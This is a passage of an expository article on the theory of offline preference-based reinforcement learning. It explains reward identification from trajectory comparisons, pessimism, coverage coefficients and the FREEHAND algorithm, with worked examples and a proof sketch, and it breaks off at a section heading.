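# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning with general function classes and trajectory comparisons

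## Choosing a policy from logged comparisons of trajectories

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose a good policy from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record consists of pairs of episodes, and the only feedback is which episode in each pair a judge preferred. The learner cannot run more episodes or ask the judge more questions.

Both restrictions have practical reasons. Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes a numerical reward after every action, but real records often lack one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) lists records that hold only an outcome for the whole episode, such as whether a checker accepted a proof, whether a patient recovered, or which of two finished runs a person liked better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and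 Xie, 2025) motivates learning from a fixed record with settings where patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and a learner that experiments on real people can do harm while it still knows little.

### The decision process and the log

A finite-horizon Markov decision process models behaviour over a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. At step h, the policy selects an action a_h in the current state s_h, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution P_h(· | s_h, a_h), which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. These distributions are called the dynamics, or transition model. Each episode produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H).

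A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions at each step. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number; a history-dependent policy may also use every earlier state and action. The true reward r⋆ gives each trajectory a number between 0 and some maximum r_max, and the value of a policy is the reward it earns on average:

J(π) = E[r⋆(τ)], with τ produced by running π.

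In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) define the log as N triples (τ₀, τ₁, o). The trajectories τ₀ and τ₁ are drawn from distributions μ₀ and μ₁, which can be thought of as coming from two logging policies, possibly identical. The label o is 1 if the judge preferred τ₁ and 0 if the judge preferred τ₀. From this log the learner must produce a policy π̂ whose shortfall, J(π_tar) − J(π̂), is at most some small ε. The target policy π_tar may be the optimal policy, but the guarantees are more useful if it can be any policy that the log covers well.

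### From rewards to labels

Something has to connect the unseen reward to the visible labels. The usual assumption is that the judge's choice is random, with odds that depend on the reward difference alone:

P(o = 1 | τ₀, τ₁) = Φ(r⋆(τ₁) − r⋆(τ₀)).

The increasing function Φ is called the link function. If Φ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the result is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the probability of preferring τ₁ equals e^(r⋆(τ₁)) / (e^(r⋆(τ₀)) + e^(r⋆(τ₁))). Two equally good trajectories each win half the time. The better trajectory wins 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The curve then flattens, so distinguishing larger gaps takes many labels. For example, the judge picks the worse trajectory about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 6 and once in 3,000 at a gap of 8.

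The model places all trajectories on a single scale, so it rules out a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) assumes only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. Most of the offline results keep the link function, because with it, preferences give information about rewards.

Comparison labels give information only about differences in reward between trajectories. Adding a constant c to the reward of every trajectory leaves r⋆(τ₁) − r⋆(τ₀) unchanged, so every label keeps its probability and no number of labels can identify c. This does not affect the ranking of policies, since the value of every policy rises by the same c. But it means that the data may support the claim that one trajectory's reward is 2 higher than another's, but not the claim that a trajectory's reward is 5. *Principled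 Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which uses linear rewards, makes the estimation problem well posed by requiring the entries of the unknown parameter vector to sum to zero.

Multiplying all rewards by two, by contrast, changes the reward gaps between trajectories and therefore the preference probabilities, so the scale of the reward can be learned if the link function is known.

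Differences in reward can also be learned only between options that the comparisons connect, directly or through other options. Suppose there is one state, one step and four actions, and the log compares A with B and C with D but makes no other comparisons. The labels can then show which action is better within each pair, but not whether A is better than C. Zhu and colleagues describe this condition using a graph with an edge between any two actions that the log compares. If the graph is connected, the data constrain all the differences.

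### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

The learner begins with a reward class, a set G of candidate reward functions. It might contain all linear functions of some known features of a trajectory, or all functions that a given neural network can represent. Most guarantees assume realizability, meaning that r⋆ is itself a member of G. Each candidate r implies a probability P_r(o | τ₀, τ₁) for every label, through the link function, and maximum likelihood selects the candidate under which the recorded labels were most probable:

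r̂ = the r in G that maximises Σₙ log P_r(oⁿ | τ₀ⁿ, τ₁ⁿ).

Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, each term of the log-likelihood is log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser), so the procedure is logistic regression on reward differences. For example, if the log contains the same pair 100 times and τ₁ won 73 of them, the fitted gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If τ₁ won all 100, the likelihood keeps growing as the gap grows, and only the bound r_max keeps the fitted gap finite. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) has the same problem in its linear model, where the maximum-likelihood parameter may exceed the assumed bound, and projects the parameter back into the permitted range.

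For linear rewards with d parameters, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated reward r̂ shrinks like √(d/n) in the number n of comparisons. They measure this error in a norm that weights each direction of feature space by how much the compared items differed along it. The estimate is accurate in directions where the log contains large differences. Using r̂ directly is a problem because the theorem does not bound the error in directions where the log contains no differences.

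### Whole-trajectory and additive rewards

The definition of r⋆ above lets the reward depend on the trajectory in any way whatever. Call such a reward trajectory-wise. An examiner's overall verdict on an essay is a good example: the worth of the last paragraph depends on what the first one promised, and there need be no way of marking sentences separately so that the marks add up to the verdict. An additive reward has more structure. It is a sum over steps,

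r(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H),

as with a robot's energy use (with a minus sign, if less is better), where the total for a run is simply the consumption at each step added up. Additivity does not make the labels any richer. A judge who compares two runs by energy still supplies one bit about the difference between two totals, and the log does not record which step was the wasteful one.

Some Markov policy is always optimal under an additive reward, but under a trajectory-wise reward the best policy may need to remember earlier steps. Suppose a two-step episode starts in state x or state y with equal probability, then moves to state z whatever the first action is. In z, the policy must name x or y, and the trajectory earns 1 if the name matches the starting state and 0 otherwise. A Markov policy earns 1/2 on average because it cannot tell in z where the episode began, while a policy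 that remembers the starting state earns 1. This cannot happen with an additive reward, because the second step's reward would depend only on z and the action taken there.

Allowing policies to depend on history makes the theory harder. Pacchiano and colleagues, who allow trajectory-wise rewards, note that the number of history-dependent policies grows faster than exponentially, and much of their technical work goes into showing that far fewer of them can be optimal under their reward model. Zhan and colleagues also search over all history-dependent policies, which is one reason their planning step is hard to compute.

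### Why a fitted reward misleads, and what pessimism does about it

Fitting r̂ and then choosing the policy that maximises expected r̂ can produce a bad policy, and the problem is easiest to see without preferences or multiple steps. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) consider a single choice among several actions, where the learner has a log of noisy numerical rewards and picks the action with the highest average. Suppose one action has a true mean reward of 0.5 and appears in the log 10,000 times, while twenty others have a true mean of 0 and appear once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The good action's average will be very close to 0.5, but the highest of the twenty single draws will typically be near 1.9, so the learner picks one of the worthless actions more than 99.9% of the time.

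Each estimate in that example is unbiased, but maximisation introduces bias because it selects for estimates that err upward. The estimates based on the least data can have the largest upward errors. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation because the choice of action and the error in its estimate both depend on the same data. The same problem arises with comparisons. In a flexible reward class, a trajectory that wins its only comparison by luck gets a fitted reward as high as the class permits.

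In online learning, the learner corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated action and seeing a poor reward. Many online algorithms deliberately inflate uncertain estimates to encourage such trials. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an offline learner, which cannot interact with the environment, gets no new state-action pairs or rewards with which to correct the error, so the overestimate remains until deployment.

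Pessimism reverses the inflation. The learner judges each policy by the least favourable estimate consistent with the data, then picks the policy whose estimate is highest. In the example above, subtracting three standard errors from every average gives the good action a score of about 0.47 and lowers each rare action's score by 3. A rare action then scores highest in about one in 200 logs.

The general argument is short. Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated value of a policy, and suppose that with high probability the estimate is within Γ(π) of the truth for every policy at once. If π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − Γ(π), then

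J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − Γ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_tar) − Γ(π_tar) ≥ J(π_tar) − 2Γ(π_tar).

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the estimate, and the middle one uses the choice of π̂. The shortfall is at most 2Γ(π_tar), which depends only on how well the log covers the target policy. For a learner that maximises Ĵ alone, the same steps give a bound of Γ(π_tar) + Γ(π̂). The second term is the uncertainty about the policy this learner selects, which its objective does not limit. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for multi-step problems with observed rewards, where the penalty is applied at every step.

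For comparison data, Zhu and colleagues show that greedy and pessimistic policies can differ in actual performance, not only in the bounds proved for them. In their example, which has four actions and a linear reward, the greedy policy on the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall falls like 1/√n. The example rules out a general guarantee for greedy optimisation under the same conditions on the data, though it does not show that greedy optimisation usually fails.

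Comparison labels leave the constant c undetermined, so the least favourable reward could shift everything downward and make any policy look arbitrarily bad, or as bad as the bounds on the class permit. Zhu and colleagues give a two-action example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first coordinate cancels in every comparison, so the uncertainty about either action's reward alone is very large, while the uncertainty about the difference between them is modest. The learner therefore evaluates J(π) minus a baseline, the expected reward under a fixed reference distribution over trajectories. This is often the distribution that generated one side of the logged comparisons. Subtracting the baseline cancels the constant and leaves a difference of the kind that labels can help estimate.

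*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy learned with pessimism avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there is high. A pessimistic learner will therefore probably pass over an excellent policy if the log contains little information about it.

### Two measures of coverage

How small Γ(π_tar) can be depends on how much of what the target policy does also appears in the log. There are two standard ways to measure this. Write d_h(s, a) for the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) for the same probability under the log. Step coverage is the largest ratio between them:

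C_st = max over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a).

Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for entire trajectories, with d(τ) and μ(τ) their probabilities under the target policy and the log:

C_tr = max over τ of d(τ) / μ(τ).

Both are at least 1, smaller is better, and either is infinite if the target policy does something the log never contains. (When μ₀ and μ₁ differ, Zhan and colleagues take the ratio against μ₀ and use μ₁ as the reference distribution.) Trajectory coverage is always at least as large as the other, because a bound on the ratio for every trajectory also bounds the ratio at every step along those trajectories.

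Trajectory coverage, C_tr, can be much larger than step coverage, C_st. Suppose there is a single state, the target policy always takes action a, and each logged action is a with probability 1/C, independently across steps. The ratio of the two probabilities of a at each step is C, so C_st = C. The target policy produces only one trajectory, a repeated H times, and a logged trajectory matches it with probability (1/C)^H, so C_tr = C^H. With C = 2 and H = 20, step coverage is 2 and trajectory coverage is 1,048,576.

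A log of 10,000 such trajectories contains about 100,000 instances of the target action, but the chance that any of them follows the target policy throughout is below 1%. Per-step coverage C and trajectory coverage are close only when the logging policy is almost identical to the target policy. At C = 1.05, for example, trajectory coverage over twenty steps is about 2.65.

Jiang and Xie use a problem like this, with two actions and a log of actions chosen uniformly at random, to explain why some offline methods need exponentially more data as the horizon grows and others do not. There are exponentially many action sequences, but they all pass through the same state, so a method can use this to pool what it learns at each step across trajectories. Pooling requires different histories to reach the same states. If the state is the complete history, as when a text generator's state is everything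 written so far, the last state and action together are the trajectory, and the two measures are equal.

Jiang and Xie's setting has a recorded reward at each step. When the data has only one comparison per pair of trajectories, it is much less clear that pooling is possible, and researchers have disagreed about whether step coverage can suffice.

### From online comparisons to offline guarantees

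Theoretical work on trajectory preferences began in the online setting, where the learner chooses which trajectories to generate and then receives a preference label. The simplest case, with one state and one step, is the dueling bandit, which researchers had already studied for about a decade. Pacchiano and colleagues credit Novoseller and co-workers (2019) with the first regret analysis for trajectories, which gave only an asymptotic guarantee. Regret is the total shortfall accumulated during learning. In 2021, Pacchiano and colleagues proved explicit regret bounds that grow as the square root of the number of rounds, assuming a logistic link, a reward linear in trajectory features, and finitely many states. Chen and colleagues extended the square-root rate in 2022 to general function classes for both preferences and dynamics. Their algorithm keeps a set of policies that might still be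 optimal and runs the pair whose comparison is most uncertain, which is impossible with a fixed log. The first offline guarantees came in January 2023 from Zhu and colleagues, for linear rewards. Later that year, Zhan and colleagues, who name that paper as the only earlier offline guarantee, went beyond linear rewards with FREEHAND, an algorithm that applies pessimism over all reward functions whose likelihood is close to the maximum.

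## The likelihood-based confidence set: the FREEHAND algorithm

FREEHAND considers every candidate reward that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does, evaluates each policy under the least favorable of these rewards, and picks the policy with the best worst case. In the basic version, which Zhan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024, the learner doesn't know the true reward but does know the dynamics, so it can in principle compute the expected value of any policy under any candidate reward.

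### The algorithm

The learner starts with the log of N labelled pairs, a reward class G, a slack number ζ, and a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories. L(r) denotes the log-likelihood of the recorded labels under a candidate reward r, and J(π; r) denotes the value policy π would have if r were the true reward. FREEHAND has three steps.

1. Find the maximum-likelihood reward r̂, the member of G with the highest L.
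2. Form the confidence set R, which contains every r in G with L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ.
3. Return the policy π̂ that maximises, over all history-dependent policies, the smallest value of D(π; r) that any r in R gives.

Here D(π; r) is the value of the policy minus the value of the reference:

D(π; r) = J(π; r) − E[r(τ)], with τ from μ_ref.

We call this the relative value of π under r. With slack ζ, a reward belongs to R if it makes the recorded labels at most e^ζ times less probable than r̂ does. For ζ = 3, that factor is about 20.

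Step 3 takes the minimum before the maximum, so it evaluates each policy under the reward function in R that is worst for that policy. This function can differ between policies, since a reward function that gives one policy a low value may give another a high value. R can include both policies' worst-case reward functions as long as neither fits the labels too poorly.

Zhu and colleagues had already built a pessimistic learner for linear rewards. Its confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on the fitted parameter vector, wide in directions where the log contains little information and narrow where it contains more. Defining that ellipsoid requires a parameter vector and a covariance matrix of features. FREEHAND's set requires only a likelihood, which can be computed for any reward class, including neural networks. The set also need not be symmetric around the fit, and the example below shows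 that the asymmetry can be extreme.

### What the reference distribution is for

The subtraction in D cancels the additive constant that comparison labels leave undetermined. If G contains both r⋆ and r⋆ − 5, then R contains both or neither, however many comparisons are logged. If it contains both, a learner that minimised J(π; r) alone over R would value every policy at least 5 below its true value, whereas D(π; r) is the same under both rewards.

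Some offline methods with observed rewards also subtract a reference value. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm by Cheng and co-workers that does this, but consider the resemblance superficial because the level of an observed reward is known, and Cheng and co-workers subtract the reference value to make their method robust.

In principle, any reference can be used. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest the feature vector that appears most often in the data, because the log will then cover more of the differences from it. Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₁, the distribution behind the second trajectory of each logged pair. The learner can approximate a candidate reward's expectation under μ₁ by averaging the reward over the trajectories τ₁ in the log. This adds an error that they estimate to be of order √(log(1/δ)/N), where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails.

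### An example with three trajectories

Suppose there are three candidate policies, which always produce trajectories A, B and C respectively. Rewards can be any numbers between 0 and 10, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The log contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B, of which A wins 700, and one comparison of C with A, which C wins.

Only two differences matter. Let g be the reward of A minus that of B, and let u be the reward of C minus that of A. The log-likelihood is

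L = 700 log σ(g) + 300 log σ(−g) + log σ(u).

The first two terms reach their maximum sum, −610.86, when σ(g) = 0.7, or g = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The last term increases with u, so maximum likelihood gives C the largest allowed reward, 10. It gives A about 0.85 and B 0. A learner that chooses by these estimates alone picks C.

Now let the reference be the trajectories in the log, almost exactly half of which are A and half B. C appears only once among the 2,002, and we ignore it because including it would change the figures below by less than 0.01. The relative values are then g/2 for A, −g/2 for B, and u + g/2 for C.

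With ζ = 3, a reward stays in R if its log-likelihood is at least −613.86, which is 3 below the maximum. For each policy, the least favourable reward is the one in R that gives that policy the lowest score.

*Policy A.* The only way to hurt A is to shrink g. With the whole slack spent on the A–B comparisons, σ(g) can fall from 0.70 to about 0.664:

700 log 0.664 + 300 log 0.336 ≈ −286.6 − 327.2 = −613.8.

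That corresponds to g = log(0.664/0.336) ≈ 0.68, and A's worst relative value is 0.68/2 = 0.34.

*Policy C.* Here it pays to spend the slack on the single comparison that C won. The requirement is −log σ(u) ≤ 3, so σ(u) can be as low as e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Then u = log(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.95. With g still near 0.85, C's worst relative value is −2.95 + 0.42 ≈ −2.5. (Moving a little of the slack to g would lower this by less than 0.001.)

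*Policy B.* The least favourable reward raises g as far as it will go, to about 1.02, which leaves B at −0.51.

| Policy | Record in the log | Relative value under the fit | Worst relative value in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | won 700 of 1,000 against B, lost 1 to C | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| B | won 300 of 1,000 against A | −0.42 | −0.51 |
| C | won 1 of 1 against A | 9.58 | −2.5 |

FREEHAND picks A. Three units of slack barely change a gap estimated from 1,000 comparisons, but they allow a reward under which C would lose to A 95% of the time and did well in the data only by chance. The set is also lopsided, since the difference between C and A can range from −2.95 to about 9.3 and the fitted value of 9.15 is almost at the top.

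The choice of A is not very sensitive to ζ. FREEHAND would choose C only if ζ were below about 0.7, and A's worst case stays positive until ζ reaches about 80. But a little more data in C's favor would change the choice. If C had won four out of four comparisons against A, its worst relative value would be 0.31, slightly below A's 0.34. With five out of five, it would be 0.62, and FREEHAND would switch to C.

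C may be the best of the three, in which case the pessimistic learner loses some reward by avoiding it. The greedy learner risks a larger loss if C is worse than A. If C's true reward were 2 below A's, it would still win a single comparison 12% of the time, and the greedy learner would choose C after every such win.

Greedy optimisation fails for the same reason in the four-action counterexample of Zhu and colleagues. The true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The log contains n − 1 comparisons of the first two actions, one comparison of the second with the third, and none involving the fourth, which is the best. In 27% of logs the second action beats the third by luck. The linear fit then gives the wrong sign to a feature that the first two actions share, and the greedy learner picks one of them, whose reward is at least 1 below the best. Increasing n does not help because it only adds comparisons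 of the first two actions, which the log already covers well.

### A coverage coefficient for preferences

How much FREEHAND can fall short of a target policy depends on whether a reward can look right on the log and still be wrong about that policy. For a candidate r, define its error on a pair of trajectories as

e_r(τ₀, τ₁) = [r⋆(τ₀) − r⋆(τ₁)] − [r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)].

This is the true difference in reward minus the difference according to r. Zhan and colleagues then define the coverage coefficient C_r as the largest value, over all r in G, of the ratio

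E[e_r(τ₀, τ₁)] with τ₀ from π_tar and τ₁ from μ_ref, divided by √E[e_r(τ₀, τ₁)²] with τ₀ from μ₀ and τ₁ from μ₁,

or zero if the ratio is never positive. The denominator is the typical size of the error on logged pairs, which the labels control. The numerator is the average error on the pairs that matter for judging the target. It keeps its sign, and it is positive when r undervalues the target relative to the reference. Rewards that overvalue the target do not enter, since a pessimistic learner has no trouble with them.

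C_r has three properties that explain most of its use.

*C_r is at most the square root of trajectory coverage when the reference is μ₁.* An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so the numerator is at most √E[e_r²] with τ₀ drawn from the target and τ₁ from μ₁. No trajectory is more than C_tr times as likely under the target as under μ₀, so this average square is at most C_tr times its value with τ₀ drawn from μ₀. Hence C_r ≤ √C_tr.

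*It is often much smaller.* In the earlier single-state example with twenty steps, the target always takes action a, and trajectory coverage is 2²⁰. There are two actions, and fair coin flips choose between them on both sides of each logged pair. If G contains every function of the trajectory, a candidate can be wrong about only the all-a trajectory, and the error would almost never show up in the log. The coefficient is then √((2²⁰ − 1)/2), about 724.

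If the reward is instead additive, each step has its own unknown bonus for choosing a, and an error in one bonus shows up in half of all logged trajectories. The worst case spreads equal errors over all twenty steps. If each bonus is off by x, the error in the numerator is 20 · x/2 = 10x and the typical error on logged pairs is x√10, so the coefficient is √10, or about 3.2. The required number of comparisons grows with C_r², which falls from about 524,000 to 10 under the additive class. This calculation assumes that logged actions are independent across steps. If they vary together, some errors in the bonuses can cancel in every logged pair, and the coefficient can be infinite even for additive rewards.

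Structure in the reward can make up for trajectories missing from the log. In the four-action example, the log lacks the best action, so its trajectory coverage is infinite. But the best action's features minus the third's equal the first's minus the second's, and the log contains n − 1 comparisons of the first and second actions. With the third action as reference, the coefficient is therefore √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that a version of C_r computed on the logged pairs is at most the coefficient in Zhu and colleagues' theorem, and that their own guarantee recovers that theorem's guarantee up to logarithmic factors.

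*It is zero when the target and the reference coincide.* The numerator is then the expected difference between two draws from the same distribution, which is zero for every r. The guarantee below becomes J(π̂) ≥ J(μ_ref), so the learned policy does at least as well as the reference.

This last result follows because a policy that reproduces the reference has relative value exactly zero under every reward, so the best worst case in step 3 is at least zero. If r⋆ is in R, the true relative value of π̂ is at least its worst case, and so at least zero. The argument requires some policy to generate the reference distribution, which holds when the reference is one side of a log that came from running policies. It also requires the exact reference. With a sample average instead, the guarantee holds up to the sampling error.

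This is a practical reason to use the logged data as the reference. With μ₁ as the reference, the learned policy is no worse than the policy that generated μ₁. It can also compete with the policy that generated μ₀, because trajectory coverage for that target is 1 and so C_r is at most 1. A reference far from anything the judge has compared would give a guarantee against a benchmark of no practical interest, and would probably raise C_r for the targets that matter.

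### The guarantee

The main theorem of Zhan and colleagues makes three assumptions. The labels follow the link-function model, the true reward r⋆ is in G (realizability), and every reward in G lies between 0 and r_max. Let 𝒩 be the bracketing number of G at precision 1/N, a count of how many essentially different preference models the class contains. Let κ be the curvature constant, one over the smallest slope of the link function on the range of possible reward differences. If the learner sets ζ = c₁ log(𝒩/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for the target policy,

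J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / N).

The constants c₁ and c do not depend on the problem. Keeping the shortfall to at most ε takes on the order of C_r² κ² log(𝒩/δ)/ε² comparisons, so halving ε takes four times as many.

The algorithm never uses π_tar, so the same π̂ satisfies the bound for every target policy at once, with a different C_r for each. If the log covers the optimal policy poorly but some decent policy well, the bound for the decent policy still applies.

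### Why the guarantee holds

The proof first shows that R contains the true reward function and that every other function in R is close to it on the logged data. It then uses the max-min order to eliminate every error except the one for the target policy.

#### The true reward stays in the set

Begin with one candidate r, fixed before anyone collects labels. For each pair, consider the ratio P_r(o)/P_r⋆(o), the probability of the recorded label under r over its probability under the truth. The label follows the true probabilities, so the expected ratio is

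Σ P_r⋆(o) · P_r(o)/P_r⋆(o) = Σ P_r(o) = 1,

where the sums run over the two possible labels. The pairs are independent, so the product of all N ratios also has expectation 1. That product is exp(L(r) − L(r⋆)).

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with expectation 1 exceeds t with probability at most 1/t. The log-likelihood of a wrong reward therefore exceeds that of the true reward by more than log t with probability at most 1/t. For a gap of more than 3, the probability is at most e⁻³, about 5%, regardless of the number of comparisons.

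The learner, however, selects the fitted reward r̂ after seeing the labels, so the bound has to hold for every member of G simultaneously. If G had M members, one could allow each a failure probability of δ/(2M) and apply a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, no member's log-likelihood would then exceed that of the true reward by more than log(2M/δ).

For an infinite class, brackets replace individual rewards. A bracket is a lower and an upper function that enclose the preference probabilities of a group of rewards. At precision 1/N, they differ by at most 1/N, summed over the two labels. The upper function f need not be a probability distribution, but its two values sum to at most 1 + 1/N, so the same calculation shows that the product of the ratios f/P_r⋆ has expectation at most (1 + 1/N)^N, which is below e. Every reward in the bracket has a likelihood no higher than that of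 f, so any upper bound for f also applies to those rewards. A union bound over the 𝒩 upper functions then shows that, with high probability, no reward in G has a log-likelihood that exceeds that of r⋆ by more than log(2e𝒩/δ).

In the theorem, ζ is at least this large, with c₁ absorbing the factor 2e. So L(r̂) − L(r⋆) ≤ ζ, and r⋆ is in R.

#### Close likelihoods mean close preference probabilities

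The confidence set would be of little use if, besides the true reward, it contained rewards that predict quite different labels. To show that it excludes them, the proof takes the square root of each likelihood ratio P_r(o)/P_r⋆(o). The expected square root, averaged over logged pairs and labels, is 1 − h², where h² is half the average of Σ(√P_r(o) − √P_r⋆(o))². Here h is the Hellinger distance between the two preference models, which is zero only if they agree on the logged pairs.

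Taking the square root brings the expectation below 1 for bad candidates, whereas before it was 1 for every candidate. Each pair multiplies a bad candidate's expected product by 1 − h², so after N pairs it is (1 − h²)^N, which is at most e^(−N h²). A candidate that predicts 64% wherever the truth is 50% has h² ≈ 0.01, and after 1,000 comparisons its expected product is below 0.00005.

Markov's inequality then gives, for a fixed candidate and with probability at least 1 − δ′,

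N h² ≤ ½ [L(r⋆) − L(r)] + log(1/δ′).

Every r in R has L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ ≥ L(r⋆) − ζ, so the bracket on the right is at most ζ. Extending the bound to the whole class through the upper functions adds another term of order log(𝒩/δ), so h² is at most of order log(𝒩/δ)/N for every reward in R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared difference between the preference probabilities under r and under r⋆ is at most 2h².

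This step came from work on decision problems in which the learner sees only noisy signals of the state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves it for models with finitely many states and signals by rounding every parameter up to a grid, so that the rounded probabilities are never below the originals. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) replaces the grid with brackets, which allows general classes. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) uses the same lemma, and Zhan and colleagues cite it from there. In those three papers the learner chooses each policy based on earlier data, so the proofs must account for dependence in the data. The argument is simpler for a fixed log because its pairs are independent.

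#### From probabilities to reward differences

The learner needs reward differences, and the link function has to be inverted to get them. Take a logged pair, and let x be the true difference in reward and y the difference under r. By the mean value theorem, Φ(x) − Φ(y) equals x − y times the slope of Φ at some point between them. That slope is at least 1/κ, so |x − y| ≤ κ |Φ(x) − Φ(y)|. Squaring and averaging over the log gives, for every r in R,

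E[e_r(τ₀, τ₁)²] ≤ c κ² log(𝒩/δ)/N.

So every reward kept in step 2 of the algorithm has nearly the right reward differences on pairs like those in the log. This conclusion relies on reward differences being bounded. Otherwise, the slope of the sigmoid could be arbitrarily close to zero and κ would be infinite.

#### The maximum and the minimum leave one error

Write D_min(π) for the smallest relative value of π under any r in R. Then

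J(π_tar) − J(π̂) = D(π_tar; r⋆) − D(π̂; r⋆)
≤ D(π_tar; r⋆) − D_min(π̂)
≤ D(π_tar; r⋆) − D_min(π_tar).

The equality holds because the same reference value is subtracted from both terms. The first inequality holds because r⋆ is in R, so the worst-case relative value of π̂ is at most its true relative value. The second holds because π̂ is chosen so that its worst case is at least as good as the target's.

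As in the general argument for pessimism, the learned policy has dropped out. The remaining term is the amount by which the reward least favourable to the target undervalues the target relative to the reference. This is the numerator of C_r for that reward, so by definition it is at most C_r times the typical error on the log. The previous step bounds the typical error, and multiplying that bound by C_r gives the theorem.

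In the three-trajectory example, A's worst case is 0.08 below its fitted relative value, while C's is 12 below. If A is the target, only the uncertainty about A enters the bound, so the much larger uncertainty about C doesn't affect it.

### Weak points

The theorem gives a rate, and for small logs its bound can be too loose to be useful. In the three-trajectory example, rewards run from 0 to 10, which makes κ about 22,000 and puts the bound on the shortfall far above 10. The confidence set is more informative. Whenever r⋆ is in R, the true relative value of π̂ is at least D_min(π̂), which the learner has already computed. For A, this lower bound is 0.34.

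Using that number still requires choosing the slack ζ. The theorem sets ζ using a constant c₁, whose value Zhan and colleagues do not specify, and a bracketing number, which is hard to calculate for a large neural network. If ζ is too small, R may exclude the true reward r⋆, and the last step of the proof then fails. If ζ is too large, the learner becomes too conservative. At the extreme, R contains every reward in G, and the learner may do no better than imitate the reference. The last step also fails if r⋆ is not in G, because the proof does not allow for a class that is only approximately right.

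The coefficient C_r cannot be computed from the logged data either, because its definition involves the true reward. FREEHAND does not need the value of C_r to run, but a user cannot check whether C_r is small for the policy they have in mind. Trajectory coverage is an upper bound on C_r that does not involve the reward, but it may be too large to be useful, as in the twenty-step example.

The more immediate obstacle is computation. Zhan and colleagues state that step 3 is hard in general. The inner problem is to find the worst reward in a set that, for a neural network, has no shape that makes the search easy. The outer problem is to find the best policy when policies may depend on the full history. With two states, two actions and twenty steps, there are about 550 billion possible histories before the last action alone, and a policy may act differently after each. Knowing the dynamics and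 the reward would not remove this difficulty, because a trajectory-wise reward may not split into per-step rewards that a planner could handle one at a time. If the reward were additive, planning for a single fixed reward would be easy, but the worst-case reward changes with the policy.

Zhan and colleagues sketch a relaxed version that replaces the likelihood constraint with a penalty so that gradient methods can handle it, but they report no experiments with either version. FREEHAND is therefore best read as a proof that a fixed log of comparisons is enough, given coverage and unlimited computing power. Later work starts from this computational problem. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the confidence sets of earlier theory computationally intractable and avoids building them, and Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning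 from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, criticize existing offline methods on similar grounds.

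## How the number of comparisons grows with the reward class

By the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND brings the shortfall down to ε with a number of comparisons of order

N = C_r² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / ε².

The reward class affects every quantity in the numerator except δ. A larger class has a larger bracketing number 𝒩 and can have a larger coverage coefficient C_r, which is a maximum over the class. A class that allows a wider range of rewards has a larger curvature constant κ.

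### Counting rewards with brackets

A candidate reward affects the labels only through the preference probabilities it implies, so the theorem's proof uses brackets to count candidates by those probabilities. A bracket at precision η consists of a lower and an upper function that bound the preference probabilities of a group of rewards for every pair of trajectories. For each pair, the gaps between the two functions add up to at most η over the two labels. The bracketing number 𝒩(η) is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class, and the theorem uses η = 1/N.

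Suppose there are only two trajectories, A and B, and a candidate may give A any probability p of winning. A bracket containing all p between 0.7000 and 0.7005 has a gap of 0.0005 for each label, or 0.001 in total. With N = 1,000, covering every p from 0 to 1 therefore takes 2,000 brackets. If the judge compares ten separate pairs, each with its own unknown probability, the number of brackets grows to 2,000¹⁰, or about 10³³, but its natural logarithm is only 76, ten times the 7.6 for a single pair.

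The logarithm comes from the union bound in the theorem's proof. Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only 2.3 to log(𝒩/δ). Some logarithmic growth is unavoidable because each label provides at most one bit, so picking one candidate out of a million takes at least 20 labels.

Zhan and colleagues note that the bracketing number here has the same order as the covering number, a more common measure. The covering number is the number of functions needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. The two measures have the same order here because a preference label has only two possible values, but they can differ when there are many possible outcomes.

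### Four reward classes

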